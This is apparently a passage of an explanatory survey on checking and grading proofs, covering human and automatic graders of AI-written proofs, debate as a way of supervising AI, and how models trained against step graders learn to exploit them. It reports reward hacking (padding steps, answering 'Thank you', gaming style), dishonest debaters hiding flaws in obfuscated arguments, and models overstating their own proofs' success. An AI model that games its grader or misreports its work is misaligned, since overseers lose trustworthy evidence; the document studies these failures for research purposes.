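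Mathematicians also state claims in ways that make errors easier to find. Step 4 is about one number, p, so there is little to test. A general rule such as "if n divides p², then n divides p" is much easier to test, and the familiar case n = 4 refutes it. Avigad thinks this is one reason mathematicians tend to state lemmas in the strongest form they can, even when a weaker one would do.

Finally, you can often reach a result in more than one way. For example, a reader who distrusts step 4 can instead count the factors of 2 in p² = 2q². The left side has an even number of them and the right side has an odd number, so the two sides can't be equal. If three independent routes each have a 25% chance of failing, all three will fail only 1 time in 64.

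Viteri and DeDeo make a similar point about the structure of proofs. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a single chain of 100 steps contains an error 63% of the time. Two independent chains of 50 steps, each enough to establish the conclusion, both contain an error only 16% of the time. Real proofs are networks in which many claims support each other, so the calculation for a single chain doesn't apply to them.

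They tested a model of how belief spreads through such networks, with doubt and confidence passing from premises to conclusions and back, on 48 machine-aided proofs and four texts written by people. At a 1% error rate, average belief in the final theorem was at least 0.93 for every machine-aided proof, and 0.94 for Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But it was also 0.91 for Spinoza's *Ethics*, a work of metaphysics laid out like Euclid's geometry. The model may help explain why readers become confident, but it doesn't show that their confidence is justified.

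Multiplying a PRM's step scores gives no credit for redundancy. If a model solves a problem in ten lines scored 0.98 each, then confirms the answer by a different method in five more lines with the same score, the solution's score drops from 0.82 to 0.74.

### Why people believe theorems

In *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, Pelc (2014) rejected the idea that confidence in deep theorems comes from the formal proofs behind them. He imagined every particle in the observable universe checking one step of a formal proof every 10⁻⁴³ seconds until the universe can no longer process information. He argued that nobody had shown that Fermat's Last Theorem has a formal proof short enough for even this machine to check, so nobody could cite the existence of such a proof as a reason to be more confident in the theorem.

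That example no longer works. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents a complete Lean proof that its model Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own. Kevin Buzzard compiled all 13.4 million lines and confirmed the result, as he describes in his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026).

Pelc's positive claim, that belief in theorems comes from a social process, holds up much better. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of the theorem, and he thinks most number theorists were completely sure. He also thinks mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the mathematics from the Lean proof.

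Pelc illustrates this social process by asking which theorems he would bet $10,000 on, if he would lose the money when anyone refuted the theorem within a year. He would bet on the Riemann mapping theorem, a result in complex analysis, although he has never seen its proof, because many people have checked and used the theorem since it was first correctly proved in 1912. He would not bet on a result of his own that he had just submitted to a journal, since the new paper might be missing an assumption.

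None of this evidence is available for a solution that a model has just written. Nobody has used the result or tried to build on it, so the grader has to rely much more on the text.

### Faults in the whole argument

Some arguments fail even if the grader makes no mistake about any individual line. The simplest case is circularity:

1. √8 is irrational, because it is twice √2, and twice an irrational number is irrational.
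2. √2 is irrational, because it is half of √8, and half an irrational number is irrational.

Both lines are true, and each gives a good reason if the other is already known, but together they prove nothing. A grader who checks only whether each line is true will pass both, but one who tracks what the author has already proved will stop at line 1, because it relies on a fact not stated until line 2.

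A term can also change its meaning along the way:

1. There are fewer even numbers than whole numbers, because the odd numbers are missing.
2. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each n can be paired with 2n.
3. This is a contradiction, so there can't be infinitely many whole numbers.

In line 1, "fewer" means that one collection is only part of the other, while in line 2, "as many" means that the two can be paired off. Each line is correct under its own meaning, and they don't contradict each other. The grader could mark line 3 as the error, but only after noticing how the meaning changed between lines 1 and 2.

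A missing case can be just as hard to trace to a single line, as with the solution of x² + x = 0 that never returned to the case x = 0. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could have had this problem because, as Buzzard notes, its main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. An earlier formal proof covers the smaller odd primes. If that proof were missing, a grader reading the main argument line by line still wouldn't find an error.

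A solution can also prove the wrong statement. If the task is to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, a flawless proof that there are infinitely many primes isn't enough. Asher (*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, 2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the Lean proof with the papers behind it. The final theorem is the right one, but some intermediate results are narrower than the published versions.

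### When nobody can find the bad step

In all these examples, a careful reader can find the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a harder case, in which an argument is wrong but nobody, including its author, can find the bad step.

Barnes and Christiano tested debate, a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two debaters defend different answers and break their arguments into smaller and smaller claims, until a judge can decide one of them. The tests used human debaters and physics problems. Barnes and Christiano found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, when a debater made true claims that were misleading together, the opponent could challenge whether the claims supported the answer. But they had no solution for what they called obfuscated arguments.

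Their logical example shows how such an argument works. A debater has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts:

1. A.
2. If A, then F.

F does follow from these two claims, so one of them must be false, but she doesn't know which. She can then defend each claim in the same way. To support claim 1, she picks another uncertain statement B and asserts "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Doing this for both claims gives her four, exactly one of which is false. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, and still only one is false.

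Each of the 128 claims is right with probability 127/128, or about 0.992. A grader who gave every claim that score would get a minimum of 0.992 and a product of 0.37, even though the argument is certainly wrong. The judge could check one claim at random, but would have only a 1 in 128 chance of finding the false one.

The honest debater may know that F is false and still be unable to say where the argument fails. She can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long honest argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for us to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. Their evidence that the problem arises in practice is limited, because they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their physics arguments.

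### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, and a human judge checks the last claim.

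The prover is rewarded for correctly predicting the estimator's errors. Suppose one of q subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. The prover can't find a badly wrong probability, so it gains very little from hiding the flaw.

The main theorem has two parts, and only the part about honest provers needs these assumptions:

- **Provability:** on nearly all questions, a single available model can correctly answer every subclaim in the argument.
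- **Stability:** if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

If both hold, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. Here d is the number of levels of subclaims. The other part limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps its average payoff to at most

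$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

The estimator can make η smaller by using more computing power. If η is tiny, a prover that is right 60% of the time earns at most about 60% of the reward guaranteed to an honest prover. Training should therefore favour correct answers, although the judge may still get individual debates wrong.

The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. The theorem also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof constructs it using the true answers, so training would have to find it some other way.

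Stability is the biggest obstacle for mathematics. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority result can stay the same even if many studies are flawed, and ρ is 4 however many studies there are. But if a proof needs all of its q subclaims, a single error makes it invalid, and ρ equals q. The new rules then lose their advantage over having the opponent challenge subclaims at random. They still protect against dishonest provers, but they may reject correct proofs.

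The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem. The definition used conditional probabilities where it needed the overall probability of each subclaim, and three of the researchers found and fixed the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

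## How are AI-written proofs marked, and how far do markers agree?

People who mark AI-written proofs usually grade the whole argument, as olympiad markers do, so they can penalise circular reasoning or a missing case without blaming a particular line. They still need a rule for skipped steps. The published rules are generally lenient on small omissions and strict on serious ones, but they differ on which omissions are serious.

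### When may a proof skip a step?

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the more detailed sets of rules. Its judges marked each proof correct or incorrect, counting it as correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points an olympiad gives for a problem. A proof that skips a step that follows "without much reasoning or manual work" loses about a point, so it still passes. The same is true of a proof with a small calculation error or a missed edge case that is easy to settle.

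A proof fails if it does any of the following:

- It calls a step trivial when it isn't immediately obvious why the step holds.
- It leaves out heavy algebra, even if it explains the method.
- It generalises from a pattern without describing the pattern rigorously or proving the properties it needs.
- It cites a theorem that a judge can't quickly find online. (Any theorem with a Wikipedia article is fine.)

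The prompt had told the models not to skip steps or call them trivial. If a model did either, judges were to assume that it couldn't derive the step. Mathematicians tend to treat students this way and colleagues more generously. Some suspicion of models is also justified. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in more than 15 solutions, often to problems that had nothing to do with geometry, and always where it seemed stuck.

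The boundary is unclear for a step that follows without much reasoning but takes a judge a minute or so to see. The judge can take off a point and pass the proof if it moves on to the next line without comment, but should fail it if it puts "trivially" in front of the same step. Read literally, the instruction to assume ignorance covers both versions, since both skip a step.

Step 4 of the √2 proof, "p squared is even, so p is even", should pass under these rules. Anyone who has trained for an olympiad sees at once why it holds, so even "clearly, p is even" would be safe. But a judge who took the assumption of ignorance seriously could fail the proof, because if the writer doesn't know why step 4 holds, the proof is missing its one real idea and the rest is routine algebra. The writer could avoid this problem by citing Euclid's lemma, the fact about primes behind the step, which has a Wikipedia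 article.

Other groups give marks instead of a verdict. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level tests from Google DeepMind. Under its marking guide, a complete proof gets 7, one with minor errors gets 6, a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results gets 1, and anything else gets 0, though human markers may use the marks in between. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) also uses a scale from 0 to 7, but with a separate marking scheme for each problem. Its dataset, ProofBench, is different from IMO-ProofBench, the proof-writing part of IMO-Bench.

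| Rules | Small omission | Serious omission | Step 4 without a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | about a point off, still passes | fails | probably passes |
| Luong and colleagues | probably 6 | 1 or 0 | 7 or 6 |
| Ma and colleagues | 1 point off in their example scheme | loses the points for that part | depends on the scheme |
| Shao and colleagues | 0.5 out of 1 | 0 | 1 or 0.5 |

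The third row depends on the scheme because somebody has to decide in advance which parts of a problem are difficult. If a scheme for the √2 proof gave two points for showing that p is even, a proof that left step 4 unexplained could lose both.

Shao and colleagues have the strictest rule on citations. A solution that relies on a result from a paper must also prove that result to score 1.

### How often two judges agreed

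The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 competition problems, written by six models. Thirteen judges, all of whom had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked the proofs over four weeks and found about 43% correct.

Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs independently, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent, then

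$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. The agreement is also well above chance. If 43% of the double-marked proofs were correct, judges guessing at that rate would agree 51% of the time, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.8. Uesato and colleagues' annotators managed only 0.34 when they looked for errors in solutions with the right answer.

Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. A calculus proof also split 109 mathematicians, but most of them kept their verdict after hearing the objection. The judges probably differed from the mathematicians because they had settled on a common standard beforehand. They helped write the rules, tried them on about 300 proofs, and had a coordinator who reviewed disagreements.

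The 5% may be a little low. After the first several hundred proofs, judges also saw a list of possible problems written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and two judges who read the same list might miss the same error. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether the judges agreed with o4-mini more often once they had the lists, and found no significant change.

The corpus shows how much a test of final answers alone can miss. On problems with a short answer, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got similar numbers right, but when judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Models also rarely admitted that they couldn't solve a problem. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions said so, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

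Automatic judges did about as well as people on this kind of right-or-wrong marking. GPT-5's verdict matched the human label on 89.3% of 292 test proofs, or 90.8% with a vote over five runs. Even a perfect judge would reach only about 95%, because some of the labels are wrong.

### What a marking scheme adds

Giving a mark out of 7 is harder, because the marker also has to decide how far an unsuccessful proof got. ProofBench has 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 problems. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the reference solutions into a marking scheme, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable.

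In one marking scheme, for a problem about the roots of a polynomial, a proof earns 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later stages. Markers take off a point for a minor gap, such as not using the fact that two roots differ, and give at most 5 if the final lemma is flawed. They give no points for merely stating a theorem.

Five experts used the marking schemes as a guide, so they could credit valid alternative methods. Some of the proofs (41%) were marked by more than one expert, and those marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

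Ma and colleagues then asked several models to mark the same proofs with different amounts of help. The table shows how far the models' marks were from the experts' on average, and how often they were within one point.

| The grader also saw | o3, average error | o3, within 1 point | DeepSeek-R1, average error | DeepSeek-R1, within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 1.68 | 49.5% | 2.84 | 33.5% |
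| a reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | 2.74 | 30.3% |
| a marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | 1.30 | 68.5% |
| both | 0.96 | 76.5% | 1.36 | 66.4% |

The marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution. Without either, o3 gave weak proofs, those that deserved 0 to 2 points, an average of 1.7 points too many. The best grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents and takes the median of five attempts. Its average error was 0.93, and it was within a point of the experts 77.7% of the time.

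Some of the benefit of a marking scheme comes from sharing it with the human markers rather than from finding more errors. When Ma and colleagues replaced the scheme with a new one, o3 agreed with the experts less, even when the same model had written the new scheme from the same prompt. Two reasonable schemes can allocate points differently. This may also be why giving automatic judges the official solution made no significant difference in the Open Proof Corpus, where they only had to decide whether a proof was correct. GPT-5's accuracy was 89.3% without the solution and 89.0% with it.

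ProofGrader gave too much credit to proofs that followed the layout of the marking scheme or used advanced methods but got the central claim wrong. It also treated some fatal errors as missing details. It marked other proofs too harshly, counting one flaw twice or requiring a justification for every tiny step.

The grader was nevertheless good at choosing proofs. Given 16 attempts at each of 29 problems, it picked proofs worth 4.14 points on average, compared with 4.62 for always choosing the best proof and 2.48 for a grader that only separated right from wrong. It also beat methods that compared proofs in pairs. Pairwise comparison worked best in the Open Proof Corpus, where it raised o4-mini's success rate from 26% to 47%, but the grader there had no marking scheme.

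### Good averages, unreliable single marks

IMO-Bench shows that an automatic marker's apparent quality depends on what one measures. Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines, and had it mark proofs by 14 public models. Its average mark for each model correlated with the human average at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

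Each of those averages covers 30 problems. If a marker is typically off by 2 points on a single proof, and the errors are independent, the marker's average over 30 proofs will typically be off by only 0.37 points. So a marker can rank models well and still be unreliable on individual proofs.

The researchers also tested how accurately models mark individual proofs, using 1,000 proofs that humans had graded. This time the models saw no reference solution or guidelines, and had to put each proof into one of four categories of roughly equal size, from correct to incorrect. The most accurate model, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

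During training, random marking errors partly cancel out over thousands of proofs, but a marker that consistently scores a certain kind of bad proof too highly will keep rewarding it.

### Rewarding a model for assessing itself

Shao and colleagues used marks on whole proofs to train DeepSeekMath-V2. They collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems that ask for a proof, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of these as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained the verifier to predict the score. If the experts gave s and the verifier gives s′, its reward is

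$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that it follows the required format.

The verifier can earn all of this reward for the wrong reasons. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by a number that might be zero. A verifier that gives it 0 because of an imaginary mistake in the first line still earns the full reward. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults named by the verifier exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded the verifier's reports to provide the meta-verifier's training data. The verifier's reward became the product of the format, score and meta-verification rewards, so it could lose the whole reward by inventing a fault.

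The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself measured this improvement, so the evidence for it is weaker than if experts had checked the reports afresh.

The model that writes the proofs had a related problem. If the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found flaws. Dekoninck and colleagues had found something similar, with three of the four models they tested judging their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. Shao and colleagues made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

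$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

The first term is the verifier's score for the proof. The second is high if the writer's score matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts the writer's explanation. The table shows the reward when the format is right and the explanation, where it affects the reward, is perfect.

| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
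| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A writer that notices a gap in its proof gains a little reward by admitting it and much more by filling it. If the verifier scored the √2 proof 0.5 because of step 4, adding the argument about odd numbers would raise the reward from 0.62 to 1.

As the writer improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so the researchers automated the labelling. They had the verifier examine each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any faults it reported. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no faults. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely.

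For the competitions, the system revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed 64 separate checks. Experts then marked the best proofs. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the highest human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO.

Passing 64 checks is strong evidence against an error that the verifier sometimes detects, but little evidence against kinds of error it never detects. If the verifier misses a given error 90% of the time, independently on each check, all 64 checks will miss it only about 0.1% of the time.

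### A small model and a strict marking scheme

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) applied the ProofBench approach to a model with 4 billion parameters. They gathered about 5,000 olympiad problems and had Gemini 3 Pro write a marking scheme for each. Each scheme gives points for intermediate results, sets out when to deduct points, and lists things that earn nothing. The small model first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 and was then trained with reinforcement learning. It made 16 attempts at each problem, and the reward for each attempt was another model's mark out of 7.

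To choose the grader's instructions, the researchers tested five prompts on 438 proofs with human marks. They compared the grader's marks with the human marks relative to the average for each problem, since a grader that is equally harsh on every attempt doesn't distort this kind of training. A strict version of the ProofBench prompt had the smallest error, 1.21 points, compared with 1.57 for a prompt based on the Open Proof Corpus. In a further test, adding a reference solution made the grading slightly worse.

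Under the strict prompt, an intermediate claim earns credit only if the proof adequately justifies it, and a plausible claim with too little support gets conservative partial credit. It is less clear how the grader should treat a proof that takes a different route from the scheme. Qu and colleagues describe the prompt as rejecting such proofs, but the printed version tells the grader to give equivalent credit for a valid alternative. It also tells the grader to "auto-penalize" the omission of a step in the scheme, which looks like a misprint for the opposite.

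The table gives the results as percentages. Gemini 3 Pro marked the two proof tests.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-Bench's short-answer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With about 22 times as much writing per problem | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (685 billion parameters) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

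Imitation accounts for nearly all the improvement on IMO-ProofBench before the extra writing. Reinforcement learning added 0.5 points, which is within the noise, but it helped much more on ProofBench. The marking schemes used in training have the same format as ProofBench's, so the model may partly have learned what earns marks in that format. But its short answers also improved by 10 points, and those were scored without a marking scheme.

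An experienced human marker read a sample of the proofs and agreed with the automatic marker on most problems, though the automatic marker was sometimes slightly more generous. They differed substantially on one problem from the 2025 IMO, where the human found an algebraic error and too many gaps in a long calculation. The team saw no clear evidence of reward hacking, but one person reading a sample could easily miss a subtle case.

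### Refereeing answers to research questions

Research mathematics has no marking schemes, and sometimes nobody knows the complete answer. *First Proof* (2026) was a first attempt to test AI on such problems. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted while anyone could try to solve them. They didn't grade the solutions, so that round produced only an informal consensus from online discussion.

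The second round, in June, worked much more like journal peer review. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and sent the 39 resulting solutions to 30 expert referees, without revealing which system had written which. Two or three referees reviewed each solution. The team planned a similar third round for August to October 2026.

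The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Some were unsure how to treat gaps, so the editors told them to count a gap as minor if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone needing to check the repair. Step 4 would easily pass this test.

The editors rated 5 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two categories.

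The hardest verdict to settle was on a solution to a problem about matroids, which are structures that generalise linear independence. The solution relied on a claim that it presented as known, but one of the two sources it cited proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but they couldn't verify it and could see that proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution, and the editors rejected it.

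Referees repeatedly saw the AI systems explain routine steps in great detail and then pass over the hardest one, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". One solution deduced its result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper, but that theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove. Another used a theorem that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, an error that a non-expert would struggle to spot. Most of the lines in such a proof can be correct, so the proportion of correct steps is a poor guide to its value.

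Citations were a problem even in correct proofs. Three solutions to a problem about Möbius bands closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, and two of them didn't cite it. Reviewers would expect a journal to reject such a submission, but the editors had decided that a correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions.

For one question, the referees had no complete answer to compare solutions with. It asks for which probabilities p an inequality about weighted sums of random variables always holds. The mathematicians who set it could prove the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected it held up to 1/3. One AI system proved it for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of values that seems to be new. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees recommended minor revisions,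 so they evidently judged whether the solution proved what it claimed, not whether it fully answered the question.

Abouzaid and colleagues don't report how long each proof took to check, but the schedule allows a rough estimate. The referees met for two days, and each of the 39 solutions received two or three reports, for a total of 78 to 117. Working eight-hour days, 30 people would have had about four to six hours per report. The Open Proof Corpus judges worked much faster, averaging about 15 proofs each per day for four weeks.

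## What do models learn when they can please a step grader without reasoning well?

Models learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. In experiments since 2024, this has ranged from long strings of empty steps to a single polite sentence.

A grader can rank finished solutions well and still fail as a training reward. When it is used only for ranking, the policy writes the solutions without feedback from it, so text that the grader badly overrates is rare. Suppose such text appears in one solution in 10,000. If the grader chooses among eight attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one contains such text is 0.08%. In a training batch with eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems, the chance is 56%. Training then makes the policy more likely to write such text again, so later batches will probably contain more of it.

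### Padding

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen with a PRM trained on rollout labels. They rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct final answers and added the PRM's score for each step to the reward. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of a set of competition problems. Rewarding answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and got worse later.

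The model had learned to pad its solutions with extra steps. Asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, ..., it wrote "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Establish formula", which scored 0.96, without giving a pattern or a formula. Its later steps shrank to single words and an emoji. Those scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but any step with a positive score raised the total reward, so the model gained by adding more. The total came to 146.

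The earlier problem of counting a 12-sided polygon's diagonals shows why adding up the scores encourages this. Suppose a model writes:

1. Each corner has diagonals to 9 others. (0.9)
2. There are 12 corners, and 12 × 9 = 108. (0.8)
3. So the polygon has 108 diagonals. (0.2)

A correct solution would replace the last step with "This counts each diagonal twice, so there are 54", which might score 0.9. The model could instead keep the mistake and write "The polygon has 12 corners" five more times before step 3, scoring 0.9 each time. It could also write only "Let's solve this step by step", scoring 0.95. The table compares these invented scores under four rules.

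| Rule | Correct | Wrong | Wrong and padded | Opening line only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 2.6 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 0.95 |
| Average them | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Take the lowest | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Clip at 0.9, then add | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

When the step scores are added, padding the wrong solution raises the total far more than correcting it does. An extra reward for the right answer doesn't solve this, because the model can always add more padding.

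The last row is one of two remedies that Gao and colleagues tried. *Clip* replaces each step's score $r_k$ with

$$\min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

where η is a threshold, 0.9 in the example. Good steps then earn nothing and weak steps cost something, so padding can't raise the total. The other remedy, *Delta*, rewards each step with the difference $r_k - r_{k+1}$. The second-to-last step keeps its own score, and the last gets no PRM reward. In a solution with K steps, the rewards from step k onwards then cancel:

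$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \cdots + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

Adding later steps therefore gives the model no extra credit for the earlier ones.

Training with both remedies and the answer reward gave 31.4% accuracy, slightly above the 30.6% from the answer reward alone. When Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models, four gained 0.2 to 0.7 points on the same test and one lost 0.4. The remedies clearly prevented the damage, but the step scores added little beyond the answer check.

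Averaging removes the direct reward for length, but a model can still dilute a bad step with good ones. In the polygon example, 22 padding steps would lift the wrong solution above the correct one. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behavior in a model when 40% of its reward was the fraction of steps marked correct. The model split simple sums into tiny steps, so a problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. With one wrong step, a 19-step solution is 94.7% correct and a 39-step solution is 97.4% correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that adding average PRM scores to the answer reward led to verbose, repetitive solutions and lower accuracy than using the answer reward alone.

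### Rewarding the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, proposed judging a solution by its weakest step. If that is step w of n, the credit for step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps up to the weakest one share its score because they led to it. Later steps get nothing, since they can't change the minimum. In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximated this by multiplying each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores:

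$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

They then added the weighted scores as usual. With their setting of T = 0.1, the wrong polygon solution gets a total of 0.202 and the padded version 0.205, so padding barely raises the total.

One experiment used a process reward model (PRM), trained on PRM800K's human labels, to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model that initially averaged 39.5% on five benchmarks. When the reward was the sum of the PRM's raw step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the average had fallen to around 30%. With the weakest-step rule, which judges a solution by its lowest-scoring step, the model reached 49.3% without using any final answers in training, compared with 48.3% for training on final answers alone.

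But 49.3% is the score of the best saved version of the model. By update 270 of the same run, the PRM's reward was rising while accuracy fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues found that this eventually happened in every run that relied only on the PRM. The policy had learned to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing.

They attribute this to how the PRM scores steps. It scores each line from the problem and the text so far, so the score for "Thank you" can't reflect that nothing follows it. The labels may also have contributed, since OpenAI's guide rates an empty remark like "Great job!" as Okay rather than Bad. Scoring a response only by its weakest step then favours one with nothing in it to criticise, as the last column of the table shows.

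Cheng and colleagues also describe two other failures:

- **Planning without solving.** Adding the scores favoured steps that discussed the problem over steps that tried to solve it. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12, a model wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never calculated anything.
- **Putting everything in one step.** One way of comparing a response's reward with those of other attempts penalised responses with more steps. The model learned to avoid the blank lines that separate steps, so the PRM had only one step to grade. In one such response, it gave the length of a triangle's median as √545 when the answer is 30.

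How a policy fails can depend on the labels used to train the step grader. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that a policy trained against an ordinary supervised PRM learned to write empty or nonsensical responses. When the researchers trained another PRM on PRM800K, but replaced the human labels with labels from their unsupervised PRM, the policy trained against it put the full solution into one long step.

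### Style and reward

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) examined two kinds of PRM that use different standards. Skywork's PRMs estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used the score after the last step. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen PRM looks for the first wrong step, so Tiwari's team used the lowest step score.

They first had GPT-4o reword solutions from ProcessBench without changing the mathematics. For example, "Compute the sum of the first three terms" became "Add the initial three numbers together". On average, rewording, lengthening, shortening or reordering the text lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.04. They then made changes that should have lowered the scores a lot. The table shows the average change for the 7-billion-parameter version of each PRM.

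| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question, same solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| An unsupported assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| An unrelated question, same solution | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs missed some serious problems. Some of the small score changes may come from solutions that already scored near 0, since ProcessBench includes many flawed ones. It is also unclear which PRM was better at noticing an unrelated question. Tiwari and colleagues say Skywork was, but Qwen did better on average.

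In the training experiment, the policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the prompts were 2024 AIME problems, and the only reward was the PRM's score. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates, and accuracy fell to 0%.

The Skywork policy learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. To see how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 once the trained policy's solutions had been reworded. The share of the gain that disappeared was

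$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

This loss is far larger than the 0.02 to 0.04 that ordinary solutions lost when reworded, although that test used the larger Skywork PRM. It suggests that the model learned a style that the PRM scores highly and that ordinary solutions rarely use. The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but that doesn't show better reasoning. Accuracy was so low that much of the remaining gain could have come from content that only looked promising.

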